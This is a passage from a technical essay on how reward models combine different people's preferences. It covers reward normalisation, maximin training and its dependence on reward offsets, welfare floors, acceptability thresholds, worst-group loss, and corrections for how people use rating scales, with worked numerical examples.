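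*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) compares each reward with all past rewards for users who share the same preferences, instead of with the rewards for the current group of answers. This should slow the drift, but the past rewards still come from the model's own answers.

### Which answers set the scale

Outside training, too, a normalised reward depends on the set of options. Suppose Ana and Ben have the utilities below. When only X, Y and Z are available, each person's utilities range from 0 to 1, so they are already normalised.

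| Option | Ana | Ben | Sum without W | Ana's rescaled utility | Sum with W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| W | −1 | 0.5 | – | 0 | 0.5 |

Without W, X wins by 1.1 to 1. Adding W doubles Ana's range, which halves her normalised gap between X and Z and makes it smaller than Ben's gap of 0.9. Z now wins, although W comes joint last and nobody has changed their mind about the other options. Variance normalisation gives the same reversal, and so does maximin applied to the range-normalised utilities.

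A language model can give a practically unlimited number of answers, so somebody has to choose a sample to normalise over. If the sample includes an insult that horrifies Ana and leaves Ben indifferent, Ana's preferences count for less in every choice between polite answers. Anyone who controls the sample can therefore shift influence from one person to another.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends normalisation by setting one scale per person for all the choices they might face, weighted by how likely each choice is. A developer could compute the variance of a person's rewards within each prompt, average it over a large fixed set of prompts, and divide all that person's rewards by the square root of the result. Adding a terrible answer to one prompt would then change the scale little. The personal shifts b_i(x) do not matter because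 they do not affect the variance within a prompt. The method assumes that each person's β is the same for every prompt.

A single scale also lets a person care more about some prompts than others. If the developer normalises each prompt separately and each offers two answers, everyone's gap between the answers is the same size, so the sum becomes a majority vote. With three such prompts, Ana might gain 10 from answer y on the first while Ben and Carla each lose 1, Ben might gain 10 on the second while the other two each lose 1, and Carla might gain 10 on the third while Ana and Ben each lose 1. The majority rejects y every time, but choosing y every time would have left each person 8 points better off. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that variance normalisation between moral theories can also recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite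 series according to every theory. This cannot happen when the weights stay fixed across prompts, because the chosen series then has the highest weighted total.

Normalising each pair of answers separately can also produce the circular majorities that make majority voting fail Arrow's conditions. A fixed scale rules out such majorities.

Using a single scale makes the result depend on the mix of prompts. If someone cares about only one topic, and that topic makes up 1% of the reference prompts, their rewards on it count five times as much as they would if it made up 25%, because the average variance is 25 times smaller. No mix is neutral, so a developer who normalises still has to decide how much each topic matters.

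### People who care little

Suppose Ana and Carla would each gain 0.01 from a short answer, and Ben would gain 10 from a long one. If these are the only two answers, normalisation gives each person a gap of 1, and the short answer wins, even though the long one would produce far more total welfare. Normalisation also gives full weight to anyone with even a slight preference, but someone who is exactly indifferent drops out of the sum because their range is zero and can't be used as a divisor.

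With learned rewards, that preference may not be real. If an indifferent annotator compares two answers 100 times, the fitted gap has a standard error of 0.2, so it will rarely be exactly zero. Normalisation then stretches this accidental gap to 1, and the annotator's random choices count as much as anyone else's preferences. A developer can limit the effect by never dividing by less than some minimum spread, as Rownak and colleagues do. But a fixed minimum is in reward units, so people whose spread is below it again count in proportion to their consistency.

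Defenders of normalisation can reply that it aims to give everyone equal influence, as in an election, where a voter who barely cares has the same vote as one who cares deeply. This reply is stronger for people than for moral theories, because a person, unlike a theory, can be treated unfairly.

The objection also assumes that the developer knows who cares little. A small spread in someone's fitted rewards can mean either that little is at stake for them or that they choose inconsistently, and the developer cannot tell which from choices alone. To maximise total welfare, the developer should add the raw rewards if people differ only in their stakes, and normalise them first if people differ only in their consistency.

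## The view that shared reference points can fix reward levels

Adding rewards across people requires a common unit but not a common zero. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group has to fix reward levels, because the zero of each group's rewards determines which group is worst off. One way to fix them is with an anchor, a reference point that gets the same value for everyone. The anchor could be the current model's answers or a standard such as "acceptable". The developer then has to defend only one equality, for instance that two groups are equally satisfied with the current model. If the groups' units also match, every other comparison of levels follows from that equality and the groups' choices.

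### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply maximin to language models. Their method first sorts annotators into a chosen number of groups, each with its own reward model. It assigns every annotator to the group whose model gives that person's choices the highest probability, refits each model to its members' choices, and repeats both steps until they converge. It then trains the language model to maximise

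min over groups g of (average of r_g under π) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

At each training step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current model and updates the model to raise that group's reward.

In the main experiment, GPT-4 simulated annotators with opposed tastes. In one test, half wanted answers that a primary school pupil could understand, and half wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. Each test had 60 simulated training users, and the sorting procedure put all of them in the right group after four rounds. Chakraborty and colleagues then trained Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, and had GPT-4 compare its answers to 50 prompts with those of the original model. The table gives the win rates by each group's standard. The pooled models learned from one reward model fitted to everyone, with the two groups in equal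 numbers or at a ratio of ten to one.

| Tastes of the two groups | Maximin | Pooled, 1:1 | Pooled, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple / expert | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| Concise / informative | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The minority does 10 to 15 points better under maximin than under the lopsided pool, but only 1 to 8 points better than in the 1:1 column. The 1:1 column is the fairer comparison because the maximin reward models also came from evenly split users. A win rate over 50 prompts has a standard error of about 7 points.

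Chakraborty and colleagues give no rule for setting the zero of each group's reward. Most of their method doesn't need one, because the sorting step and the alignment gap use only differences in reward. The alignment gap measures how badly a pooled model serves a group. It is the best value of the training objective that a model could achieve for the group minus the value that the pooled model achieves, so any constant in the group's reward cancels. The maximin objective has no such subtraction, so the choice of zeros can affect its result. In the experiment, the zeros were whatever the fitting procedure produced. The win rates suggest that these zeros did not leave either group much worse served than the other, but the method does not ensure this in other cases.

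### What an undetectable shift does

Suppose group G values answers X and Y at 3 and 1, and group H values them at 0 and 1. The lowest reward is 0 for X and 1 for Y, so maximin picks Y. Now add 4 to both of H's rewards, a change that is undetectable from comparisons between X and Y. The lowest reward becomes 3 for X and 1 for Y, so maximin picks X. The sum favours X in both cases, by 3 to 2 before the change and 7 to 6 after it.

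A trained model can also mix the answers. If it gives X with probability p, and c is the number added to H's rewards, then G's average reward is 1 + 2p and H's is 1 − p + c. The lower of the two is as high as possible where they are equal, at

p = c/3,

for any c between 0 and 3. By choosing c, a developer can therefore get any mix of the two answers out of the same data.

The problem is not confined to maximin. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, study a family of rules that combine rewards r_i with weights α_i as

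(Σ α_i · r_i^k)^(1/k), for k ≤ 1.

At k = 1 this is a weighted average, and as k falls towards minus infinity it approaches maximin. With equal weights and k = ½, Y beats X in the example by 1 to 0.75. If we add 4 to H's rewards, X beats Y by 3.48 to 2.62. Every rule in the family except the average depends on where the zero is set, including all those that give extra weight to low rewards.

### Offsets as handicaps

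The effect of an offset on training follows from a short derivation. The lowest of several numbers is also their smallest possible weighted average, so the maximin objective equals

min over w of Σ_g w_g · (average of r_g under π) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the group weights w_g are at least zero and add up to one. This expression is concave in the policy and linear in the weights, so the developer can find the best policy for each set of weights first and minimise over the weights afterwards. For fixed weights, the best policy is the usual one for the combined reward Σ_g w_g·r_g. Putting it back into the objective gives a closed form, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, derive for training under safety constraints. Adapted to group weights, and for a single prompt, it is

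D(w) = λ · log( average over π_ref of exp(Σ_g w_g·r_g(y)/λ) ).

The weights that minimise D are the ones that maximin training ends up using. If the developer adds c_g to the rewards of group g, the factor exp(Σ_g w_g·c_g/λ) comes out of the average, and the function becomes

D(w) + Σ_g w_g · c_g.

Each offset therefore adds a fixed penalty for every unit of weight on its group, which moves the minimum towards groups with smaller offsets. The next table shows this for G and H, with λ = 1 and a reference policy that gives X and Y equally often.

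| Added to H's rewards | Weight on G | Weight on H | Chance of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 67% |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 88% |

Training ignores G in the top row and H in the bottom row. The penalty for leaving the reference policy keeps the chance of X between 27% and 88%, but within that range the result is again c/3.

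With many prompts, D is an average over prompts, and each group's handicap is the average of its prompt-specific shifts b_g(x). Adding the same number to every group's handicap changes nothing, so with two groups the only unknown that matters is the difference between their handicaps. A developer can calculate the effect of this difference with little compute. Huang and colleagues minimise their version of D using stored answers from the reference policy and train the language model only once, at the end. Repeating that minimisation with a range of values for the difference would show, before any training, how much the group weights depend on it.

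### Anchoring on a policy or a set of answers

Choosing an anchor fixes one of the offsets that fit the data. If the anchor is worth a_G on G's scale and a_H on H's, setting both values to zero has the same effect as adding a_G − a_H to H's rewards. The table applies several anchors to the example, with no penalty for departing from the reference policy.

| Anchor | What it treats as equal for G and H | Added to H | Chance of X |
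|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy that gives X half the time | Satisfaction with the untrained model | 1.5 | 50% |
| Reference policy that gives X 90% of the time | Satisfaction with the untrained model | 2.7 | 90% |
| Human-written answers, 20% of them like X | Satisfaction with what the writers produced | 0.6 | 20% |
| Each group's best outcome | Satisfaction with getting exactly what the group wants | 2 | 67% |
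| Acceptability thresholds of 1.5 for G and 0.9 for H | Satisfaction with a barely acceptable answer | 0.6 | 20% |

Setting the average reward of human-written example answers to zero is harmless when there is one pooled reward function. When each group has its own function, doing this assumes that the writers served every group equally well. If the writers mostly shared H's taste, they served H better, but setting every group's average to zero hides this, and the trained model then reproduces the writers' mix of answers.

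Xiong and Singh use a policy as the anchor. Their reward functions represent objectives such as safety and helpfulness, and they require every function to have the same average under a known base policy. This removes the free constant in each function, which is necessary for their estimates to be well defined. If each function instead represented a group of people, the same requirement would assume that all the groups are equally satisfied with the base policy.

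Huang and colleagues also measure scores relative to a policy, in their case the reference policy. Their constraints require the trained model to beat the reference policy by a set margin on each safety property, whereas earlier work required a minimum average score. The two forms are mathematically equivalent if the developer knows the reference policy's average score. However, adding a function of the prompt to a safety score can change whether a model meets a fixed minimum, but it doesn't change the model's improvement over the reference policy. A developer who applied maximin to such improvements would not need to know the groups' offsets.

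This choice of zero favours the status quo. In the example, neither group can gain unless the other loses, so the largest gain maximin can secure for both is zero, and the model stays where it started. If pretraining already favours G, using the rule means accepting that advantage as the fair starting point. Where some answers suit both groups better than the reference policy does, maximin will move the model towards them, and the case for measuring improvements is stronger.

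An anchor of this kind fixes the zero, but each group's unit still depends on how consistent its members are. Suppose that, compared with the reference policy, X is worth 3 more to G and 0.8 more to H, while Y is worth 1 more to G and 2 more to H. Maximin then chooses X 31% of the time. If H's members were twice as consistent, H's fitted gains would be 1.6 and 4, and maximin would choose X 68% of the time, even though H prefers Y. Greater consistency makes H's gains look larger, so H appears better off and maximin protects it less. If the gains were summed instead, the same change would give H more weight.

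### Distance from each group's best outcome

A developer could also measure how far each group falls short of its own best outcome and make the largest shortfall as small as possible. The alignment gap of Chakraborty and colleagues has this form and could serve as the training objective. The offsets cancel, and the reference policy no longer defines what counts as a loss. Using each group's best outcome as the anchor means treating all groups as equally well off when they get exactly what they want.

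Measuring each group's shortfall from its own best outcome is hard to accept if one group's best available answer is still poor. Suppose a model can give excellent answers in English but only clumsy ones in a minority language. If speakers of each language get the best answers the model can give them, both groups have a shortfall of zero. The rule protects a group from being passed over in favour of others, but not from a model that can't serve it well.

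The best outcome also depends on which policies the developer allows. Brodkey and colleagues measure each group's shortfall against the best fixed policy for that group, and they require all policies to stay within a set divergence from the reference policy. If the reference policy rarely produces the answers a group likes, the group's best permitted outcome is low, so its measured shortfall is small.

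More consistent groups get more protection when the developer counts shortfalls from a high anchor rather than gains from a low one, which has the opposite effect. In the example, the shortfalls are 2(1 − p) for G and p for H, where p is the chance of X, which G prefers. These are equal when p is 67%. If G's members were twice as consistent, G's shortfall would be 4(1 − p), and the chance of X would rise to 80%.

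Brodkey and colleagues tested their group-conditioned method on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and used held-out ratings to measure welfare. The distortion ratio for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Calculating this ratio requires a zero point, which came from the ratings. The researchers could have trained the same policies with comparisons alone, but they could not have calculated either ratio.

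### Floors in place of maximin

Maximin ranks groups by level, which requires both a common zero and a common unit, while a welfare floor requires less. Wojtowicz and colleagues study a model that chooses between two options at a time, and measure each person's welfare relative to a coin toss. They maximise total welfare while keeping every person at or above a floor. The solution is an ordinary weighted sum in which people who would otherwise fall below the floor get just enough extra weight to keep them at it.

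One possible floor is zero, so that nobody does worse than with random choices. Another limits each person's loss to a given fraction of the most they could have gained. Multiplying a person's rewards by a positive number doesn't affect whether a model meets either floor, because negative rewards stay negative and the permitted loss grows in proportion to the rewards. The developer can therefore check both floors without knowing how consistent anyone is.

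The floors limit how much harm a mistaken unit can do, but if the developer maximises a sum, the choice among models that respect the floors still depends on units. Suppose that, compared with a coin toss between X and Y, G and H may each lose at most half of what they could gain. The chance of X must then lie between 25% and 75%, and maximising the sum of rewards gives 75%. If H's rewards were ten times as large, the permitted range would stay the same, but maximising the sum would give 25%.

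A floor set at the maximin value, which Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider, lacks this advantage. The floor is the same number for everyone, so stretching one person's rewards can change both the floor and which models satisfy it.

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied floors to the preferences of 2,387 annotators in Community Alignment, a dataset of choices between chatbot answers. Some annotators did worse than a coin toss under the model with the highest total welfare, under pooled training, and under the rule that answers each question as a randomly drawn annotator would. The floors removed these losses but reduced average welfare, and higher floors reduced it further. Most of the reduction came from protecting a small number of annotators. Its size is measured in units of the annotators' choice noise, but whether a given model leaves someone worse off than a coin toss does not depend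 on those units.

The coin-toss baseline also rests on an assumption about levels. In this framework, the most a person can gain over random choices equals the most they can lose, so zero is halfway between that person's best and worst results. Someone for whom every option is bad has the same zero as someone for whom every option is good. A zero floor therefore guarantees that the model's choices do not work against a person on balance, but not that the person finds the answers any good.

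### Thresholds of acceptability

To find out whether people consider answers good enough, a developer has to ask more than which of two answers is better, for example by having each annotator also mark single answers as acceptable or not. In a Bradley–Terry model, an annotator would mark an answer with reward r acceptable with probability σ(r − τ), where τ is the annotator's threshold. This is equivalent to comparing the answer with an imaginary one of reward τ. Setting τ to zero for everyone gives all the annotators' rewards the same reference point but does not equalise their units.

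Fang and colleagues use two thresholds, which fix the unit as well. In their Gaussian model, the value of an answer varies around a mean r with standard deviation s. Let q₁ and q₂ be the chances that the value exceeds a lower threshold τ₁ and an upper threshold τ₂, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points at which the cumulative normal curve equals q₁ and q₂. Then

r − τ₁ = s·z₁ and r − τ₂ = s·z₂.

Subtracting one equation from the other removes r, which leaves

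s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂), and so r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

If the thresholds are −1 and 1, and an answer exceeds the lower one 84% of the time and the upper one 50% of the time, then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so s = 2 and r = 1. If a second answer exceeds them 98% and 84% of the time, then z₁ is about 2 and z₂ is about 1, so s is again 2 and r = 3.

If every group labels answers against the same two thresholds, and the thresholds mean the same to all of them, the offset and multiplier of each group's rewards are fixed. This gives cardinal full comparability, under which a developer may use either the sum or maximin. Health economists similarly use two anchors, giving death the value 0 and full health the value 1 for everyone.

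The labels in Fang and colleagues' main experiments came from models, not people. An existing reward model or one of two DeepSeek language models scored the quality of each answer. The researchers then subtracted the average score and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles. With Llama-3.2-3B trained on the MultiPref data, accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark rose from 73.2% for the Gaussian model without anchors to between 78.4% and 82.1% with anchors. On another benchmark, PPE-P, a plain Bradley–Terry model scored 59.3%, slightly above one of the anchored versions at 58.2%.

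These results show that the extra labels can improve a pooled reward model. They are not evidence about reward levels across people, because the method pools all annotators and the labels reflect the judging model's rating of each answer. Those ratings alone could explain the improvement on RewardBench. The labelling also departs from the theory, which treats each label as a fresh draw from the same varying values that produce people's choices. A fixed cut-off applied to a fixed score always gives an answer the same label, so its q₁ and q₂ are 0 or 1. The formulas have no finite solution in that case, so the fitted values depend on how the network generalises between similar answers.

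If a developer applied the same recipe to separate groups, each with its own scores and its own 25th and 75th percentiles, a quarter of the answers would exceed the upper threshold for every group, even one that found nearly all of them useless. This normalises each group's scores by the spread of their middle half, which erases differences in level between groups. If one judge instead scored the answers for everybody, all groups would get identical labels, which would not show how satisfied each group is.

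The thresholds carry information about levels only if the members of each group do the labelling themselves and everyone means the same thing by "acceptable". In the example with thresholds of 1.5 for G and 0.9 for H, maximin gives X 20% of the time. If G had a stricter threshold of 2.7, the chance of X would be 60%, because a stricter standard makes G look worse off at every answer. An annotator who knows how the developer will use the labels therefore has a reason to be strict. To detect honest differences in standards, survey researchers use anchoring vignettes, which are fixed descriptions that everyone rates.

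### Worst-group loss

A developer can also protect groups without any anchor, by looking at how well the model predicts each group's choices. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, train a language model to minimise the highest average loss of any group. They build on direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model and treats

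λ · log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))

as the reward of answer y. A group's loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss on its comparisons, so the offsets cancel. During training, the algorithm multiplies each group's weight by a factor that grows with the group's loss, so the groups that the model predicts worst get the most attention. On survey data about global opinions, this reduced the loss of the worst-performing groups and narrowed the differences between groups.

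The method avoids comparing levels partly because it avoids most of the conflict between groups. Ramesh and colleagues add the user's group to the prompt, so the model can answer each group differently, whereas G and H in the earlier example had to share one mix of answers. With unlimited flexibility, the model could give every group its own best policy. In practice its training and capacity are limited, and the group weights decide only how it divides them.

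A group's loss can also be high for reasons unrelated to how well the model serves it. Suppose the members of one group pick their favourite answer 95% of the time, and those of another pick theirs 60% of the time. Even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.20 on the first group and 0.67 on the second, because the second group's choices are less predictable. The second group therefore has the higher loss until the model is so bad for the first that it gives their favourite answer only a 51% chance of winning. Up to that point, improving the model for the first group does not improve the objective.

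The group with the noisiest labels thus gets priority, whether the noise comes from careless annotators, closely matched answers or disagreement within the group. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case objective may be too conservative, and also consider a compromise between it and the average loss. A more direct correction would be to take each group's loss and subtract the lowest loss that any model could achieve on that group. A developer can estimate this minimum by training a model on that group alone. The difference is the group's distance from its own best outcome, measured in prediction error instead of reward.

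## The view that people should rate answers directly

A developer who needs to know how satisfied people are, or how much they prefer one answer to another, can ask them. *Perceptual adjustment queries and an inverted measurement paradigm for low-rank metric learning* (2023) illustrates the information that comparisons leave out. Pairs of answers scored 1 and 2, 9 and 10, or 1 and 10 all yield the same comparison, although both answers are bad in the first pair, both are good in the second, and the third has one of each.

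Supporters of ratings treat comparability between people as a measurement problem. People use rating scales differently, but researchers can study the differences and try to correct for them.

### How developers collect ratings

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected both ratings and comparisons of the same answers. Annotators scored two answers to a prompt on five-point scales for helpfulness and several other qualities. They then chose the better answer and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Three to five people judged most pairs.

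A regression reward model learns to predict ratings by minimising the squared error. Trained on helpfulness scores, such a model reached 93.0% on RewardBench, compared with 91.5% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on the comparisons. A combination of the two reached 94.1%. If a developer fits a regression model to everybody's individual ratings, with unlimited data its reward for each answer is the average rating. The model therefore combines people's views by adding up their ratings, whereas a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by the Borda rule.

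Ratings can also miss differences that comparisons detect. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, the combined comparison still favoured one of them in 45.5% of cases. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports that converting people's scores into comparisons typically produced more errors than asking for comparisons directly, and that scoring usually took longer.

Sliders record strength of preference more finely. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, had people compare two robot movements, P and Q, by moving a slider towards the better one. In their model, a user without noise sets the slider to

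ψ = [r(P) − r(Q)] / (α·δ),

up to a limit of 1 in either direction. Here δ is the user's largest reward gap between any two movements, and α is the fraction of δ at which the slider reaches its end. In simulations and two user studies, robots learned a user's preferences better from sliders than from plain choices. But if all of a user's rewards double, δ doubles too, and the slider stays where it was. The answers reveal each gap only as a share of that user's own largest gap. Comparing two people's sliders therefore assumes that their largest gaps are equal, as range normalisation does.

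Ratings of single answers also record levels. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, most of whom then talked with some of 21 language models. After an opening prompt, each participant saw up to four answers and rated them on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that earlier scores would not influence later ones.

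Kirk and colleagues chose ratings partly because they show how strongly people prefer an answer, and because a researcher can derive rankings from ratings but not the reverse. They concede that ratings are less comparable between people. In hindsight, they suggest also collecting rankings, or asking people what an answer is worth to them in money, although the same sum means more to a poor participant than to a rich one.

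Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models using only which answers each participant scored higher, and counted small differences as ties. They estimated how well a model serves a population by averaging the scores. They state that averaging assumes everyone uses the scale in the same way, and they repeated the analysis using the rate at which participants chose each model, with similar results.

PRISM also contains 40 cases in which different participants rated the same answer to the same prompt. The highest and lowest scores differed by 35 points on average. One greeting from a chatbot received scores of 1, 24 and 100. In 44 other cases, the same participant rated identical answers to one prompt, and the scores differed by only 6 points on average. Carelessness with the slider therefore explains little of the disagreement between participants. The rest could come from different tastes or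 different uses of the scale.

### A model of scale use

Let u_i(y) be person i's utility from answer y, on a scale that is comparable between people. Suppose that the person reacts to the answer with an internal reading of

a_i·u_i(y) + b_i + error,

and gives a rating of k if the reading falls between the cut-points c_(k−1) and c_k. The shift b_i makes a person generous or harsh, and the stretch a_i determines how much of the scale they use. If the cut-points also differ from person to person, someone may reserve the top rating for perfection or avoid the middle of the scale. Scale-use heterogeneity is the name for all these differences.

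The next table shows four people who get the same utility from each of three answers. The first three share cut-points of 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and nobody makes errors.

| Person | Utility 2 | Utility 3 | Utility 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (stretch 1, shift 0) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben (stretch 1, shift −1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Carla (stretch 2, shift −3) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Dan (cut-points of 1, 1.9, 4.2 and 4.9) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

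If each person shifts and stretches a fine slider by unknown amounts, person i's ratings have the form a_i·u_i + b_i. These ratings have cardinal non-comparability, as do learned rewards when people's consistency may differ. If each person may also bend the scale in their own way, only the order of each person's ratings is meaningful. Ratings support more comparisons between people than choices do only if people use the scale alike or a researcher can find out how their use of it differs.

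### What an average of ratings assumes

The average rating of an answer is the average of a_i·u_i(y) plus the average shift. If the same people rate every answer, the shifts do not affect the ranking, but each person's stretch a_i acts as a weight on u_i(y). If different people rate different answers, the shifts also affect the ranking, so an answer can rank lower just because its raters were harsher.

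Suppose Ana gives answer X a 5 and answer Y a 1, while three other people each give X a 3 and Y a 4. X has the higher total rating, 14 to 13. But if all four care equally about the difference between the answers and Ana just uses more of the scale, Y has the higher total utility, and X wins because of how Ana uses the scale.

A five-point scale limits this influence because nobody can rate two answers more than four points apart, whereas a summed Bradley–Terry reward has no such limit. But an annotator who knows that the developer will average the ratings has a reason to use only the end points.

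Labels for strength of preference have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues multiplied the Bradley–Terry loss for each pair by 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether the chosen answer was slightly better, better or much better, and obtained 92.7% on RewardBench. They compare this weighting to sampling the pair repeatedly. If a developer applied the weights to individual labels, one person who calls X "much better" would outweigh two who call Y "slightly better".

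Wang and colleagues combined the labels first. They averaged the three most similar judgments of each pair, and dropped pairs where even these three differed widely or their average was a tie. Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88 on a measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Much of that rise is automatic, since the procedure selects judgments for their similarity. It removes judgments from people with unusual preferences as well as from people who use the scale in unusual ways.

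### Corrections based on the ratings themselves

The simplest correction subtracts each rater's average from their ratings. This removes the shift b_i but leaves the stretch. It also needs enough ratings per person to estimate the average well. John Langford, who helped run a machine-learning conference in 2012, reported that normalising reviewers' scores there was generally harmful. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, link this to small samples.

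A z-score also divides by the rater's standard deviation, as variance normalisation does with learned rewards. Researchers who evaluate machine translation have long used z-scores to combine the judgments of strict and lenient assessors. This makes sense if assessors score random samples of the same translations for accuracy. The samples should be about equally accurate on average, so a persistent difference between assessors' scores probably reflects how they use the scale.

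When people rate answers to their own questions, converting each person's ratings to z-scores can hide real differences in answer quality. Suppose one person rates three answers 70, 80 and 90, and another rates three answers 10, 20 and 30. Both sets of z-scores are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. This correction is right if the second person is just a harsh rater, but if the model answers that person's questions badly, it removes the evidence of that. Kirk and colleagues describe the same ambiguity using an optimist and a pessimist, and conclude that PRISM's data are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

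In PRISM, the raw and normalised scores gave the same ranking of the 21 models. This is to be expected when models are assigned to participants at random, because harsh raters then lower every model's average by a similar amount. The matching rankings are little evidence that comparisons between groups of people are reliable, because harshness and dissatisfaction both lower a group's average.

Hierarchical models handle small samples better. They treat each person's shift and stretch as draws from a population and pull uncertain estimates towards the population average. For the shift alone, the estimate is

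[n·v / (n·v + e)] · (rater's mean − overall mean),

where n is the number of ratings, v is the variance of shifts between people, and e is the variance of a rating around that rater's own mean. If v is 100 and e is 400, the model treats half of the difference as a shift after four ratings, and 91% after forty.

A well-known model of this kind, by Rossi, Gilula and Allenby (2001), describes each survey respondent by a shift and a stretch. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023) that methods like this one, which infer scale use from the survey answers themselves, confuse it with real differences between people. More ratings make the estimates more precise, but someone who is dissatisfied with everything still looks like a harsh rater.

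### Calibration questions

To separate the two, Benjamin and colleagues ask about things that should be the same for everyone. Their calibration questions include short descriptions of people's lives and pictures, such as a circle whose darkness the respondent rates from 0 to 100. In a survey of 3,358 online workers, people who rated the calibration items highly also tended to rate their own well-being highly, and people who spread out their ratings did so on both.

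Apart from random error, each person's calibration answers were close to a linear function of everyone else's, so one shift and one stretch per person described them well. Suppose the average respondent rates two circles 30 and 70, and Ben rates them 40 and 60. Ben's stretch is (60 − 40)/(70 − 30) = 0.5, and his shift is 40 − 0.5 × 30 = 25. If he rates an answer 55, that corresponds to (55 − 25)/0.5 = 60 on the average respondent's scale.

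For any one person, a single mistake can distort the result. Had Ben rated the second circle 50 by mistake, his stretch would be 0.25, his shift 32.5, and his corrected rating 90. Benjamin and colleagues find that individual corrections based on a few questions are biased and noisy, so they estimate averages, variances and correlations for whole populations. These estimates are enough to compare the average satisfaction of large groups, but not to give each annotator a corrected reward function.

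Their correction strengthened the relationship between people's height in ordinary units and their rating of it from 0 to 100, which suggests that the correction removes real differences in scale use. It barely changed how life satisfaction varied with demographic characteristics but changed several results for anxiety. After they removed both random error and differences in scale use, the variance of well-being between people fell by more than half.

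Ratings of pictures can reveal only habits that carry over from one question to another. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that these habits account for about three fifths of the variation in scale use. The rest is specific to the topic, so a person may rate circles like everyone else and still be unusually strict about chatbot answers.

In *The Ordinal Annotation Game*, Pinitas (2026) found that among people tracking the colour or pitch of a stimulus, those who adjusted their ratings more often agreed more with the majority. Among five researchers rating how engaging a video game was, those who adjusted more often agreed less. Pinitas concludes that people judge abstract qualities by private criteria, but the second group was very small and the two groups also rated different materials.

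### Arbitrary miscalibration

Wang and Shah ask what we can learn from ratings without knowing how people use the scale. Each reviewer j turns an item's true value x into a score f_j(x), where f_j can be any strictly increasing function. In the simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. Rankings are useless here because neither reviewer has scored both items.

Picking the item with the higher score can also be no better than guessing when a different reviewer scores each item. Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better item 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, while a strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. The lenient reviewer's item always gets the higher score, so this rule is right half the time. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule beats guessing for all possible reviewers.

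They then prove that a randomised rule does. It picks the item with the higher score with probability

[1 + w(d)] / 2,

where d is the difference between the scores and w is an increasing function between 0 and 1, such as d/(1 + d). In the example, the difference is 0.8 if the lenient reviewer gets the better item, and the rule is then right 72% of the time. If the strict reviewer gets the better item, the difference is 0.4 and the rule is right 36% of the time. The average is 54%. The rule gains because, whatever the reviewers' habits, the better item's lead is larger or its deficit smaller than the worse item's would be under the opposite assignment.

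This shows that uncalibrated scores can carry information beyond their order, contrary to common belief. But the advantage over using only the order can be tiny, and the theorem assumes that each item has a single true value that all reviewers perceive. It does not show how to add the utilities of people who want different things.

### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers faced the same problem with questions about health and politics. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) repeats an example from Amartya Sen. The Indian state of Kerala has the country's highest life expectancy and its highest rate of self-reported illness, while Bihar, with much worse health care, reports very little illness. Labelling the ends of the scale in words, as PRISM does, helps but is often not enough.

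King and colleagues ask respondents to rate themselves and several imaginary people on the same scale. In a survey about political influence, all the characters lack clean drinking water. One supports an opposition candidate who is likely to win and has promised to fix the problem, while another cannot vote and suffers in silence. Since everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in how people rate the characters reveal differences in how they use the scale.

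The method depends on two assumptions:

- Response consistency: a person uses the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for themselves.
- Vignette equivalence: everyone perceives the situation in a vignette as being at the same level, apart from random error.

Suppose a developer wants to know how well an answer served each annotator. One vignette could describe a user who got a usable answer after two corrections, and another could describe a better outcome, in which the user got everything they needed at once. Two fixed answers would be a poor substitute for these vignettes, because people with different tastes may really differ in how much they like the answers, which would violate vignette equivalence.

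The simplest correction replaces each rating with its position relative to the vignettes. With two vignettes there are five positions: below both (1), equal to the lower one (2), between them (3), equal to the upper one (4) and above both (5).

| Person | Lower vignette | Upper vignette | Answer | Recoded position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
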